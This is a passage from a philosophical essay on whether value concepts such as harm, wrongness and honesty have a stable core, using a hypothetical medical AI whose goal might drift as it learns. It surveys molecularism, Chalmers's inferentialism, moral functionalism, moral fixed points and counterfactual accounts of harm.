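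The core of the second AI's concept also includes fever, because treatment depends on fever and fever depends on nothing else in the list. When the second AI makes the same discovery, it loses part of its core, so its goal changes. Yet the two AIs made the same six inferences before the discovery and make the same four after it. It would be strange if having thought less about fever made an AI's goal depend more on it.

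Requiring a core inference to support at least two others would exclude fever, but it would also exclude reason, because each has only one dependent inference in the second AI. The core would then no longer include the AI's tendency to treat harm as something to avoid. We could give reason a second dependent by adding an inference from "this patient has kidney disease" to "there is a reason against giving drug D". But someone else could do the same for fever by listing the reasons for two fever treatments separately. The scores therefore depend partly on how finely we divide up what the AI does.

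They also become a matter of degree when removing one inference only weakens another. Suppose removing comparison from the first AI lowers its confidence in each of the four dependent inferences by 30 percentage points, because it has some other evidence for each of them. Removing reason lowers its confidence in treatment by 90 points. Comparison has the larger total effect, by 120 points to 90, but reason has the larger effect on a single inference, by 90 points to 30. The idea of explanatory priority does not determine which measure to use or how large the effect must be.

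Backup support causes a worse problem. Suppose that the AI also infers harm from any damage to the body, and that this would be enough to support its inferences about drug D and fever. Removing either comparison or the inference from bodily damage alone would then leave both inferences in place. Neither would appear to support them, although together they do. The case of the two nurses has the same structure, with one mistake backing up the other. We could remove inferences in groups, but six inferences form 63 groups, and twenty form more than a million.

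Even if every way of applying a concept depends on one criterion, that criterion might not be part of the concept's meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of polio. There was probably a time when every way of recognising the disease, including asking a doctor, depended on a set of symptoms such as paralysis. But "all polio cases exhibit paralysis" was never true by definition, and researchers later found that a virus causes the disease. An AI might similarly detect harm only through a score that measures how fast patients are deteriorating, even though harm is not the same thing as the score.

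For some concepts there may be no small base. According to the encyclopedia, it is doubtful that a few uses of "positron", "space" or "species" support all the others, and their uses may instead come as a loose package, any part of which scientists might revise. The encyclopedia also suggests that people may be unable to tell by introspection which of their uses are basic. The medical AI might be just as unreliable if the hospital asked it to identify its own basic uses.

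### Defaults that can be wrong

The explanatory rule helps explain the case of the AI that rejects the comparison because of the two nurses. If the strict comparison supported everything else, giving it up should have stopped the AI from thinking that drug D harms anyone. The AI still thinks so, so something weaker must have supported that belief, perhaps the inference that harmed patients are *normally* worse off.

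Rey thinks that linguistic meaning may consist of such defaults. On this view, the part of the mind responsible for language supplies instructions that speakers usually follow, but science or good sense can override them, so an analytic claim could turn out to be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analyticity and Chomskyan Linguistics* applies this to an example of Putnam's. "Cats are animals" might be a default that comes with the word "cat", and we might still discover that cats are robots controlled from Mars. Likewise, the AI could override the default about harm in a few odd cases without losing the concept.

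This makes room for dissent, but we still need a way to tell a default of meaning from an ordinary belief that the AI holds firmly. According to one linguistics textbook, it is part of the meaning of "trot" that whatever trots has four legs. But according to the encyclopedia, a trotting spider might surprise us only because of what we know about spiders. The encyclopedia contrasts such cases with "Sue likes pistachios at all", which is ungrammatical and usually stays ungrammatical inside a longer sentence, as in "it is widely believed that Sue likes pistachios at all". "Some bachelor is married" is absurd but grammatical, and so are longer sentences that contain it.

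By that test, the welfare inference looks like a belief. It would be silly to say that a drug harmed a bedpan, but "it is widely believed that the drug harmed the bedpan" is grammatical. Noam Chomsky, whose linguistics inspired this approach, has sometimes defended analytic connections and sometimes come close to agreeing with Quine, but he insists that only empirical research can settle the question. We might not learn much about an AI from research on the human language faculty, because an AI may store word meanings and medical facts quite differently than people do.

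### Telling cats from dogs

A core must also distinguish its concept from others. Block objected that traditional analyticities are too few to separate "cat" from "dog", because each one about cats and kittens has a counterpart about dogs and puppies. Adding "cats are feline" and "dogs are canine" doesn't help unless something else distinguishes "feline" from "canine". A theory that derives all meanings from inferences can't treat those two words as primitive, as the linguist Jerrold Katz could.

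One reply is that cats and dogs look different. Block answers that if the inference from "dog" to "barks" is excluded because it isn't analytic, it would be hard to justify including a dog's look in the role of "dog". That is a good objection to using analyticity to draw the line, but the rules in this section draw it elsewhere. Devitt can distinguish the two words by what they refer to. Horwich can include the look if it explains why people call certain animals dogs, and leave out barking if people only learned about it from animals they already called dogs. On Horwich's rule, though, a blind person who recognises dogs by their bark might have barking in the core and not the look. Block mentions two ways out. One is to include every inference, which is holism, and the other is to extend inferential roles into the world outside the head, which gives up on a purely internal core.

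No source applies the problem to HARM, but it arises there in a worrying form. Replacing "harm" with "benefit", "worse" with "better" and "against" with "for" in the three original candidates produces a matching core for BENEFIT: a benefited patient is better off than they would otherwise have been, an act can benefit only a being that can fare well or badly, and the fact that an act would benefit someone is a reason for it. The two cores have the same structure, so they distinguish HARM from BENEFIT only if something else already distinguishes WORSE from BETTER or AGAINST from FOR.

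Action most obviously breaks the symmetry. An AI tends to avoid acts it judges would harm someone and to perform acts it judges would benefit someone. A molecularist can count these transitions as part of the core if inferential role includes the steps from thought to action. But a list of inferences between judgments, even analytic ones, would not be enough to distinguish an AI that prevents harm from one that prevents benefits.

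### Inferences that survive counterfactual suppositions

Sellars and Brandom, who explain meaning through inference, choose the constitutive inferences in another way, by whether they hold in counterfactual cases. Salis (2015), in *Counterfactually robust inferences, modally ruled out inferences, and semantic holism*, illustrates this with an example from Brandom. If the coin in my pocket were copper, it would melt at about 1,083 °C, so the inference from "copper" to that melting point helps to constitute the concept COPPER. If every coin in my pocket happens to be copper, I can safely infer that any coin in my pocket is copper. But a nickel coin would not become copper if I put it there, so that inference doesn't help to constitute the concept.

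The rule also covers inferences that don't depend on laws of nature. If Barack Obama were a bachelor, he would be unmarried, and no physical law makes this true. The constitutive inferences don't have to be a priori either, because people often need experiments to find out which ones are robust. Whether an inference is constitutive depends on whether it actually holds across such suppositions, not on whether anyone thinks it does.

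This has an attractive result in the fever case. Moderate fevers that help patients don't harm them, so the inference from fever to harm was never a good one and never belonged to the core. The AI used to be wrong about its own concept and is now less wrong. The same is true of the second AI, however firmly it once connected fever with harm.

The rule includes too much. Drug D presumably harms people with kidney disease because of facts about chemistry and kidneys that would hold in many other situations. The rule therefore places this truth in the core of HARM, along with every other robust truth about what harms people. That core is large, and no AI or doctor knows more than a fraction of it. It is stable because the laws of nature are stable, not because anything inside the AI stays the same.

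Brandom says that every newly discovered law changes our concepts. Salis disagrees, arguing that the laws were there all along and only our grasp of the concept has changed. For Salis, an ordinary speaker needs only a minimum grasp, meaning a few of the inferences an expert would make. But which inferences these are depends on what most speakers happen to know, and most doctors might once have inferred that a fever was harmful. The AI acts on its grasp of the concept, not on undiscovered laws, so its behaviour can still drift as that grasp changes.

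Robustness also comes in degrees. Drug D might do no harm if the patient took an antidote with it, and the comparison fails in some situations too, as the case of the two nurses suggests. So this test gives no obvious reason to rank the comparison above a fact about a drug.

Salis argues directly for only half of the rule, namely that inferences that are not robust are not constitutive. The examples are persuasive. A black T-shirt would not turn red if someone put it in a wardrobe full of red ones, so being in the wardrobe is not part of the concept RED. Salis can't find a clearly constitutive inference that fails such a test, and challenges holists to find one. If this is right, strict holism is false. For example, if every patient on Ward 4 today has suffered some harm, the AI can learn this without changing its concept of harm, since a healthy patient who moved to the ward would not suffer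 harm just by being there.

Salis then argues that if the inferences outside the core stay outside it, those inside must be stable too. But this follows only if we have already sorted all the inferences. The negative test excludes accidental generalisations about wards and wardrobes, but it doesn't settle whether thousands of medical generalisations are constitutive, and an AI in a hospital will keep revising those.

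### Rules for applying a concept

Chalmers (2021), in *Inferentialism, Australian-Style*, starts from a different kind of inference, from a description of a case to a verdict about whether the concept applies. In this two-tier theory, most concepts get their content from inferences that connect them, directly or indirectly, to a small number of basic concepts, which get their content in some other way.

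Let D be a full description of a possible scenario in basic terms, and let S be a sentence such as "this patient suffered harm". S is true in the scenario if an ideal reasoner could know "if D, then S" a priori. Applying this test to every scenario gives a function from scenarios to truth values, which Chalmers calls the primary intension of S. Primary intensions are a kind of narrow content. Oscar and his twin associate the same primary intension with "water", and it picks out H2O in a scenario like Earth and XYZ in one like Twin Earth.

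Chalmers had already proposed that such rules for applying a concept settle what follows from it. Consider three scenarios:

- D1: drug D damages a patient's kidneys, and she would otherwise have recovered. She suffers harm.
- D2: a moderate fever speeds a patient's recovery and has no bad effects. The fever doesn't harm him.
- D3: a nurse gives a patient the wrong dose just before another nurse would have done the same. The first nurse harms her.

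If a patient suffered harm, we can conclude that the scenario isn't D2. We can't conclude that the patient is worse off than they would otherwise have been, because in D3 they suffer harm without being worse off. An AI that works this out understands its concept of harm better without having changed it.

The fever case becomes equally simple. The AI used to think that patients with moderate fevers were in scenarios where the fever slows recovery, and then learned that many are in scenarios like D2. It has changed its opinion about which scenarios are actual, but not its verdict on any of them. No empirical discovery can alter a concept's content if that content consists of verdicts on every possible discovery.

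This would answer content drift well if real thinkers could do it. No human can consider a description of a whole world, so Chalmers suggests building up the function from simpler rules, some of which have exceptions. His example is KNOWLEDGE. If a claim isn't true, or a person doesn't believe it, they don't know it. If it is true and they believe it with justification, they provisionally count as knowing it. But if their belief rests on a falsehood, they don't know it after all. The thinker goes through the rules until one gives a conclusive verdict. If none does, the last provisional verdict stands, and if there isn't one, the case is indeterminate.

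We can try the same for HARM:

1. If something can't fare well or badly, nothing harms it.
2. If an event leaves someone worse off than they would otherwise have been, it provisionally harms them.
3. If it doesn't leave them worse off, it provisionally doesn't harm them.
4. If it injures them and some other cause would otherwise have done the same, it harms them.

The third rule gives a provisional verdict of no harm for both the helpful fever and the nurse's dose. The fourth rule overturns that verdict for the dose, but nothing overturns it for the fever. This small set of rules gives the right answer in both cases without mentioning fever. Chalmers expects any list this short to have counterexamples, but it might still be a good approximation.

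The hospital could also use this approach to tell apart the two AIs discussed under the removal procedure. Before the discovery, it could ask each AI to suppose that a moderate fever speeds a patient's recovery and does nothing else, and then to say whether the fever harms the patient. The first AI would say no, because it relied on the comparison. The second might say yes, because it connected fever with harm directly. If so, their concepts differed all along, and the discovery may have changed the content of the second AI's goal.

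But the second AI might reply that such a fever is impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises this kind of problem for Carnap, who proposed finding out what "horse" means to someone by asking them about possible cases. If "possible" just means free of formal contradiction, a married bachelor counts as possible until we replace "bachelor" with its synonym "unmarried man". If it means imaginable, people who know little physics will count curved space-time as impossible. Carnap needs the cases that are possible given what the words mean, which leads back to Quine's circle.

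Chalmers admits to a similar difficulty. Plausibly, whether an inference is a priori depends on the content of the thoughts involved, in which case apriority can't explain that content. To avoid this circularity, Chalmers would pick out the right inferences by some psychological mark. They might be the ones that thinkers find primitively compelling, never give up, or experience in a distinctive way. These marks are imperfect, since an AI could find the inference from fever to harm compelling even though it isn't a priori. Chalmers calls this difficulty the most serious objection to the theory and is far from certain that anyone can meet it.

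Chalmers sets aside people who have a concept only by deferring to others, and he looks for only a sufficient condition for mastering a concept. This makes the theory more useful to a designer than to a philosopher who wants to know what every thinker's concepts are about. A hospital that builds an AI needs only one reliable way for it to have the concept HARM.

It would also have to check the bottom tier. The rules above use the concept of being worse off, and Chalmers lists GOOD and OUGHT among the concepts that may be basic. If they are, inference can tie HARM firmly to GOOD, but something other than inference has to keep GOOD the same.

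### Cores that depend on a purpose

Brigandt doubts there is one correct core. Like Jackman, Brigandt is a moderate holist, and treats inferential roles as belonging to the same concept if they are similar enough. How similar they have to be depends on what we want to explain.

Early twentieth-century geneticists, for example, agreed that parents pass on genes and that this explains patterns of inheritance, but some thought a gene was part of a chromosome and others thought it was a state of the whole cell. A historian who wants to compare all of these scientists with later molecular biologists can ignore this disagreement and ascribe a single concept GENE to them all. But to explain why research groups ran different experiments, a historian needs several concepts, because the groups' choices depended on what they thought a gene was. The same geneticist's word "gene" therefore corresponds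 to both a broad concept and a narrower one.

On this view, the fever case has more than one right answer about whether the medical AI's goal changed. If the hospital wants to know whether the AI still protects patients, it can treat the AI's concepts of harm before and after the discovery as the same, and so the goal as the same. If an engineer wants to know why the AI recommended fewer fever drugs in June than in May, they may find it useful to distinguish two concepts of harm, and so two goals.

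One objection is that a goal would then have no fixed identity, since two auditors could disagree about whether the AI had kept its goal and both be right. Brigandt replies that this is pluralism about meaning, not a denial that meanings are real. Once we specify a purpose, it is an objective matter which concept someone has. Similarly, linguists have no general rule for separating a dialect from a language, but they can say exactly which features they used to identify a particular dialect, and anyone can check whether a speaker has them.

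That is a fair answer for historians, who choose their categories after the event. Brigandt explicitly denies that there is any rule for dividing up concepts in advance. But a hospital needs to decide in advance which changes would count as a new goal. Otherwise it could excuse any change later by choosing a convenient purpose, and so could an AI that monitored its own goals.

The hospital could fix the goal's definition when it approves the AI. For example, it could list a few hundred cases and count the goal as unchanged as long as the AI gives the same verdicts on them. This test would be definite, but the AI could pass it and still change its mind about cases that nobody had thought to include. The hospital could instead count the goal as unchanged as long as the AI still protects patients from harm. But it would then be relying on its own concept of harm, which could also change as its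 doctors learn more about fevers.

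## Whether value concepts have a core

Philosophers usually test their criteria for a core on concepts such as BACHELOR, COPPER and IF. Few people dispute that bachelors are unmarried, but people often disagree about whether an act is harmful, good, wrong or honest, and about what would make it so. If these value concepts have cores, some claims about harm or wrongness should be beyond such dispute. The candidates include platitudes that people learn along with the words, moral truths that would seem almost mad to deny, and formal features that all moral judgments share.

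### Platitudes

Jackson and Pettit (2023), in *Moral Functionalism*, hold that moral words get their meanings from their places in folk morality, the theory of right and wrong that ordinary people share. It has three kinds of clauses:

- input clauses lead from nonmoral descriptions to moral ones, as in "killing is typically wrong";
- internal role clauses connect moral claims with each other, as in "what is best is always permissible";
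- output clauses connect moral beliefs with action, as in "people who believe they ought to give up meat tend to become vegetarians".

The output clauses make motivation part of a value concept's role.

Jackson and Pettit define all the moral terms together. Let folk morality be one long sentence, T(M1, …, Mn), where M1 to Mn are the moral terms. They replace each term with a variable. If "right" is the term Mi, then:

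y is right if and only if ∃x1 … ∃xn [y has xi and T(x1, …, xn)].

A right act has whatever property fills the place of rightness in the theory. Suppose the theory had three clauses: breaking a promise is usually wrong, nothing wrong is permissible, and people tend to avoid what they believe is wrong. Wrongness would then be a property that meets three conditions: most broken promises have it, no act has both it and the property that fills the place of permissibility, and people tend to avoid acts they believe have it.

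If folk morality defines the moral terms, most ordinary learning won't change their meaning. Folk morality might contain the clause that it is bad to make people suffer, but it is unlikely to mention moderate fevers, so a discovery about fevers wouldn't change the meaning of "bad". A change of moral opinion could, though. If every clause counts, giving up one affects all the moral terms, because the theory defines them together. In that case the view is holist about moral beliefs, even though it is molecularist about medical ones.

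Jackson and Pettit's main evidence is the way people argue about ethics. Critics of utilitarianism, which says that we should do whatever produces the most happiness, object that it sometimes allows us to punish the innocent, that it demands too much, and that nobody could live by it. These objections concern the input, internal role and output clauses respectively. Jackson and Pettit think the argument would be over if utilitarians could answer them all, which is what we should expect if these clauses give moral words their meaning. But the clauses might be good evidence about what is right without being part of the meaning of "right", just as paralysis was a sign of polio but not part of the word's meaning.

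Folk morality also contains prejudices and contradictions. People's first reactions to different versions of the trolley problem, which asks whether to kill one person to save several, often conflict. Jackson and Pettit therefore define moral terms by *mature* folk morality, the theory people would converge on after removing such faults. If this worked for HARM, today's changes of opinion wouldn't have to change the content of the medical AI's goal, because the mature theory would have determined that content all along. But nobody could list the core yet, and nothing inside the AI would contain it, so the AI could act only on its present opinions.

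There may not even be one mature theory. Jackson and Pettit concede that people might end up with several consistent theories that resemble each other, and that some moral disagreements would then be merely verbal. They also consider the objection that "impermissible" seems to keep its meaning while we argue about whether killing is ever permissible except in self-defence. They reply that the verdicts people express depend on what their words mean, and ask what else could fix the meanings of moral words. On their view, people can disagree about which substances are poisonous only if they agree on what it takes to be poisonous. This describes a concept with a core well, but it doesn't fit ethics very well, because utilitarians and their critics disagree about what it takes to be right.

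Jackson returned to the problem in a chapter of *Conceptual Engineering and Conceptual Ethics* (2020), a collection that Burgess, Cappelen and Plunkett edited. He finds a reasonable amount of agreement about the clauses when people state them roughly, but not when they try to make them precise. He still thinks that reflection might produce agreement, but he now puts more hope in asking what moral words are for. If two people both want to see the doctor first, it helps if one of them can say that the sicker person ought to go first. Moral words might refer to whatever properties best explain why using them settles such conflicts. This would at least give us a principled reason to prefer some clauses to others. But Jackson mentions three very different properties that rightness might turn out to be:

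- maximizing expected utility;
- being what a fully rational and informed version of ourselves would resolve to do;
- conforming to principles that nobody could reasonably reject.

He deliberately doesn't choose between them.

### Moral fixed points

The platitude that killing is typically wrong is safe partly because "typically" leaves room for exceptions. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau (2014), in *The moral fixed points*, propose more specific claims. They list ten, including these:

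- it is wrong to engage in the recreational slaughter of a fellow person;
- it is wrong to humiliate others simply for pleasure;
- there is some moral reason to help people in distress if helping is very easy and costs very little;
- the interests of others are sometimes morally weightier than our own.

These claims apply only to beings like us in worlds like ours, since killing might not be wrong if the dead came back to life a few minutes later. "Wrong" here means *pro tanto* wrong, so an act can be wrong even if other considerations outweigh what counts against it.

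Cuneo and Shafer-Landau argue that the fixed points are conceptual truths because they have four features typical of such truths. They are necessary if true. They mark the boundaries of their subject, so a system of norms that left most of them out wouldn't be a moral system. Denying them bewilders people who understand them. People can know them just by understanding the concepts involved.

The fixed points can form a molecularist's core of WRONG only if having the concept requires accepting them. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau hold that a conceptual truth is true because of the nature of its concepts, which they take to be abstract objects outside anyone's head. It doesn't follow that everyone who has the concepts accepts it. They say that a nihilist who denies all the fixed points has a "conceptual deficiency", which could mean that the nihilist lacks the concept WRONG, or has it but fails to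 acknowledge its obvious implications because of a clever philosophical argument. If the second is possible, the fixed points aren't constitutive of the concept in the molecularist's sense.

Cuneo and Shafer-Landau think that anyone who rejects a large number of the fixed points isn't really thinking about morality, though they don't say how large. This would give WRONG a loose core in which no single claim is indispensable, as in Lewis's definition by any two of three inferences.

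Evers and Streumer (2016), in *Are the Moral Fixed Points Conceptual Truths?*, reply on behalf of error theorists, who think that nothing is right or wrong. They compare the fixed points with the claim that God rewards benevolence. A Christian might think that no faith without this claim could count as Christianity, but the claim can't be a conceptual truth, because God's existence isn't one. At most, it is a conceptual truth that *if* God rewards anything, God rewards benevolence. Similarly, it is at most a conceptual truth that if anything is wrong, recreational slaughter is. Error theorists can accept that conditional, so they need not be conceptually deficient.

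Evers and Streumer deny that "unmarried men are bachelors" would then need an "if" as well. Being a bachelor takes nothing more than being an unmarried man, they argue, whereas an act can be wrong only if there is such a thing as wrongness. If Cuneo and Shafer-Landau deny this, they have to answer the anti-moralist, whose concept WRONG-ANTI guides action and blame just as WRONG does for us. The anti-moralist considers it a conceptual truth that *stopping* recreational slaughter is wrong-anti. If concepts alone can make moral claims true, the anti-moralist's claim seems as true as ours.

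This is a serious problem for Cuneo and Shafer-Landau, who want to defend moral realism, but it is useful to the molecularist. WRONG and WRONG-ANTI have the same connections with motivation and blame, but they differ in which acts they apply to. Conditional fixed points capture that difference without requiring anyone to believe that anything is wrong. They are probably the best substantive candidates for the core of WRONG. But an AI could accept all ten and still hold almost any view about euthanasia, consent or which patient should get the last bed.

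### Supervenience and reasons

Formal features don't depend on which acts are wrong. The most widely accepted is supervenience, the principle that two acts exactly alike in every nonmoral respect are also alike morally. Jackson and Pettit point out that hardly anyone denies this, and they take it to be necessary and a priori. An agent with the concept WRONG might therefore have to be ready to infer that if one amputation was wrong, another exactly like it in every nonmoral respect was wrong too. No medical discovery would give an AI a reason to stop making this inference.

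Supervenience is about as stable as a candidate could be, but it does very little to distinguish one value concept from another. It holds for RIGHT, WRONG, GOOD and BAD alike, and the anti-moralist can accept it for WRONG-ANTI. The philosopher R. M. Hare's test has a similar weakness. According to Cuneo and Shafer-Landau, Hare counted a commitment as moral if it was universalizable and of overriding importance, and someone could have such a commitment to almost anything.

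A link to reasons does more to separate WRONG from RIGHT, because wrongness counts against an act. But philosophers disagree about how strong the link is. Richard Joyce thinks that a moral system must include the concept of categorical reasons and assume that they exist. These are reasons that apply to people whatever they want. Joyce doesn't believe there are any, so he is an error theorist. Jackson and Pettit prefer to relax demanding clauses when nothing in the world satisfies them. People had thought that atoms were indivisible, but when physicists split the atom, they didn't conclude that there were no atoms. It would be reasonable to treat "wrong" the same way. If instead the strong link to reasons is in the core, and Joyce is right that there are no categorical reasons, then no act is wrong.

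### Moore's open question

The English philosopher G. E. Moore argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that no list of natural features could define "good". Suppose someone proposes that "good" means "pleasant". We can sensibly ask whether something pleasant is good, but it would be silly to ask whether something pleasant is pleasant. Moore thought that if the two words meant the same thing, the two questions would too. He expected the same result for every proposed definition, and he concluded that goodness is a simple property that nobody can define.

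This is weak as an argument about properties, because people could once sensibly ask whether water was H2O, even though it is. As an argument about meaning, its strength depends on which of the two notions of analyticity Boghossian distinguishes, metaphysical or epistemological, is meant. On the epistemological notion, understanding an analytic claim is enough to justify accepting it, so a question that remains open to people who fully understand it is good evidence that the answer isn't analytic. But a claim might also be true because of the nature of its concepts without being obvious to the people who use them. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau rely on this possibility. They think it is a conceptual truth that someone can have a justified, true belief without having knowledge, although this was far from obvious before Edmund Gettier published his counterexamples in 1963. Moore's argument therefore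 doesn't rule out conceptual truths about goodness that aren't obvious to people who have the concept.

Such truths wouldn't help the molecularist much, because people who understand a concept may not be disposed to make an inference whose validity is hidden from them. The core has to consist of fairly obvious inferences, which are the ones Moore's question tests best. The test isn't conclusive, because people may call a question open while still being inclined to answer it one way. But it gives a reason for caution about HARM, since "This left her worse off than she would otherwise have been, but did it harm her?" sounds like a real question, and philosophers have debated it for decades.

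### What counts as harm

The comparison between how a patient fares and how they would otherwise have fared comes from the most popular philosophical theory of harm, the counterfactual comparative account. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, compares our world with the most similar possible world in which an event never happens. The event harms someone overall if and only if they fare better in that other world. AI researchers have also adopted the account. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) uses it to build a formal measure of harm, partly because ordinary instructions about harm are so unclear. Someone who tells a machine not to allow humanity to come to harm might mean that it must not cause harm by doing nothing, or that it must not miss a chance to help.

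Immerman, in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, discusses an imaginary case that causes trouble for the account. The basketball coach Bobby Knight loses his temper with a philosopher called Phil and chokes him. Knight has been learning anger management techniques, without which he would have dismembered Phil. Let Phil's welfare be 100 if Knight leaves him alone, 60 if Knight chokes him and 0 if Knight dismembers him. If Knight hadn't choked Phil, he would have dismembered him, so Phil is 60 points better off for being choked. The account implies that the choking didn't harm Phil, and even that it benefited him.

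This is a case of preemption, in which one bad event prevents another that would have been at least as bad. The two nurses are another example, because the first nurse's wrong dose keeps the second nurse from making the same mistake.

The account can also imply that a harmless act is harmful. In another of Immerman's cases, someone cheers up a sad friend with kind words. If they hadn't, they would have taken her out for a meal, which would have cheered her up more. The kind words leave the friend worse off than she would have been, so they are harmful on this account.

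Immerman proposes comparing what an agent did with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Hanna instead compares the act with what would have happened if the agent hadn't acted on the same fundamental intention. Knight acted to hurt Phil, and if he hadn't wanted to hurt anyone, he would presumably have left Phil alone. Immerman objects that Knight might also have the delusion that hitting people with a baseball bat makes them better. Without the intention to hurt Phil, he would then have tried to help him this way, with even worse results.

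| Case | Intuitive verdict | Standard account | Hanna | Immerman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight chokes Phil instead of dismembering him | harm | no harm | harm | harm |
| Knight chokes Phil, but would otherwise have "helped" him with a bat | harm | no harm | no harm | harm |
| Kind words replace a meal | no harm | harm | no harm | no harm |
| The first nurse's wrong dose preempts the second's | harm | no harm | no harm | no harm |

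Immerman's account does best, but it has trouble with the nurses. If the first nurse had done nothing, the second would have given the same dose, and the patient would have been no better off. Immerman deals separately with cases involving several agents. Johansson and Risberg argue in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm* that the account also fails when an agent does several things at once. Suppose a nurse presses on a patient's wound with one hand and gives a wrong injection with the other. If the nurse had done nothing, the patient would have bled to death. The injection surely harms the patient, even though doing nothing would have been worse.

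Other philosophers change different parts of the account. Fred Feldman distinguishes the state of affairs in which Knight chokes Phil from the one in which Knight attacks him. Phil would have been fine if Knight hadn't *attacked* him at all, so the attack harmed him although the choking didn't. Immerman finds it hard to accept that the choking did no harm. Contextualists say the relevant alternative depends on the conversation. On Alastair Norcross's version, there are no deeper facts about which acts really harm people. *Some Acts Really Harm* defends the standard account against this conclusion. Thieme, in *The question-centered account of harm and benefit*, thinks the mistake is to judge every act by the same criterion, when only some alternatives are relevant to the question a situation raises. Neil Feit suggests that several events can harm someone together even if none of them does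 so alone, which might explain what went wrong in the case of the two nurses. *Plural harm* argues that Feit's version of this idea fails and doubts that any other version will solve the problem.

One could also give up the comparison. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) points out that the same kind of case refuted a simple theory of causation, on which an effect wouldn't have happened without its cause. If two people throw stones at a window and the first stone breaks it, the first stone caused the damage even though the second would have done the same. Formal theories of causation can handle such cases, and the paper uses one to define harm. On this definition, the first nurse harms the patient because that nurse's dose caused the injury. *Counterfactual harm* also uses formal causal analysis to deal with these cases, but keeps the counterfactual account.

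Adam Wingårdh argues in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026) that the account gets most ordinary cases wrong, not just unusual ones like preemption. That would make the comparison a poor default for a molecularist. In most ordinary cases, he thinks, it is neither true that the victim would have been better off without the harm nor true that the victim wouldn't have been. For example, if someone breaks a leg on the way to the airport, there may be no fact about how the rest of the trip would have gone without the injury. If Wingårdh is right, the comparison often gives no answer even when people have no doubt that there was harm.

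The comparison also conflicts with another candidate for the core, the inference from harm to a reason against the act. If the kind words harmed the friend, there was a reason not to say them, which seems absurd. Some defenders of the counterfactual account respond that harm matters less in ethics than people usually think. *Feit on the normative importance of harm* (2023) argues that the most elaborate version of this response fails. But the response still shows that someone can defend the comparison by weakening the link between harm and reasons. Someone else could keep the link and give up the comparison, and both would still be talking about harm.

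The counterfactual account uses the concept of being worse off, but it is supposed to work with any theory of well-being, whether well-being consists in pleasure, getting what one wants or something else. De Villiers-Botha (2018), in *Harm*, argues that the account is not neutral in this way, because people already rely on views about well-being when they judge whether someone has suffered harm.

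A designer could avoid these debates by choosing a definition and building it in. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines a causal measure of harm relative to an AI's internal model of the world. The measure is the probability, according to that model, that decision d1 leads to a bad outcome in a situation where a baseline decision d0 had a good one. Suppose the medical AI uses this measure, with treating a fever as the baseline. Before the fever discovery, it might calculate a 30% chance that leaving a moderate fever alone would harm the patient, and afterwards a 5% chance. The number changes because the AI's model has changed, but the definition stays the same, which is the stability a molecularist would want. However, the definition assumes a variable that records which outcomes are good, and someone still has to decide whether a causal measure or a counterfactual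 one captures what the hospital means by harm.

Nearly everyone in the debate about harm accepts that to harm someone is to affect their well-being badly in some way. An agent who rejected even this would be hard to recognise as having the concept, and this claim also distinguishes HARM from INJUSTICE and DISHONESTY. So Ben Bradley, another critic of the counterfactual account, may be too pessimistic in recommending that moral theorists stop using the concept of harm altogether. But the shared claim doesn't settle any of the disputed cases. Philosophers disagree about *how* a harmful act affects well-being, and they still seem to share the concept when they do.

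### Concepts that people can't stop arguing about

In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie argued that people who use certain concepts properly will always disagree about how to apply them. He called these concepts "essentially contested", and his examples included art, democracy and social justice. People use such a concept to credit something with a valuable achievement, whose several parts they can reasonably rank in different ways. The concept can also be revised when circumstances change. Each side knows that others reject its criteria, and uses the concept partly to argue against their criteria.

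Gallie illustrates this with an imaginary sport in which the champions are whichever team plays best, with no points system to decide which team that is. Some supporters care most about speed and others about accuracy, so each group insists that its own team are the true champions. Both groups understand the word "champions". The supporters could settle the argument by agreeing on a scoring system, but that would change the game.

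A molecularist who puts criteria in the core of a value concept has trouble explaining disagreements over those criteria. If accuracy is part of the core of CHAMPION, the supporters who care about speed have a different concept, and the two groups aren't really disagreeing. Gallie explains their disagreement by saying that both groups trace their style of play to the same original team, whose authority they accept. Two sides arguing about democracy could similarly appeal to the same democratic tradition. But a shared history isn't an inference, and most of it lies outside the heads of the people arguing, so an identical copy of the medical AI in a world with a different history might not share the concept.

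Molecularists could reply that the two sides share an abstract core and disagree about how to fill it in. For example, everyone might agree that democracy is rule by the people but disagree about who the people are and what it takes for them to rule. Ronald Dworkin drew this kind of distinction between a concept and the rival conceptions of it. The reply is plausible, and it also suits HARM, which doesn't fit all of Gallie's conditions because harming someone isn't an achievement and there is no original harm that everyone admires. But on this reply, a change from one conception to another isn't content drift. If the medical AI switched from the standard account of harm to the causal one, it would begin to count the first nurse's dose as harmful, but its concept of harm would stay the same. People who approved the goal with the standard account in mind might think the goal had changed.

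### Thick and thin concepts

Philosophers call concepts such as CRUEL, RUDE and HONEST thick because they describe an act as well as evaluating it. GOOD and OUGHT are thin because they evaluate an act but barely describe it. Thick concepts seem more likely to have the core that a molecularist needs. As Cuneo and Shafer-Landau report, Philippa Foot argued that there are limits to what could count as rude, whatever attitude someone takes to it. If someone called it rude to sit quietly in an empty room, we would need much more explanation to understand them.

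It is much harder to find descriptive inferences for GOOD. William FitzPatrick, whose argument Cuneo and Shafer-Landau discuss, points out that a fast processor helps make a computer good, and that sharpness is a virtue in a knife but not in a coffee cup. These descriptions come from the standards for computers and knives, not from GOOD itself. Without them, we are left with claims that link one thin concept to another, such as that what is best is permissible. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau think that WRONG is more like a thick concept than most philosophers suppose, because it must apply to recreational slaughter. But this gives WRONG descriptive content only in extreme cases.

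HONEST has a more plausible core. If someone tells a patient something they believe is false, to make the patient believe it, they aren't being honest with that patient. This inference uses no evaluative terms, and a new discovery about fevers or drug D gives nobody a reason to abandon it. An AI with the goal of being honest with patients could therefore learn a lot of medicine without changing the core of its concept. CRUEL is similar, since a natural candidate for its core is that a cruel person causes suffering and either enjoys it or doesn't care.

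People still disagree about borderline cases. Suppose a patient asks whether a treatment will work, and the AI replies that many people recover, although it knows that people with this patient's condition rarely do. Some would call the reply dishonest because it misleads, and others would call it merely evasive. People also disagree about placebos and white lies. But people who disagree about all of these cases can still agree that lying to a patient about a scan is dishonest, and that inference is more informative than anything they could agree on about GOOD.

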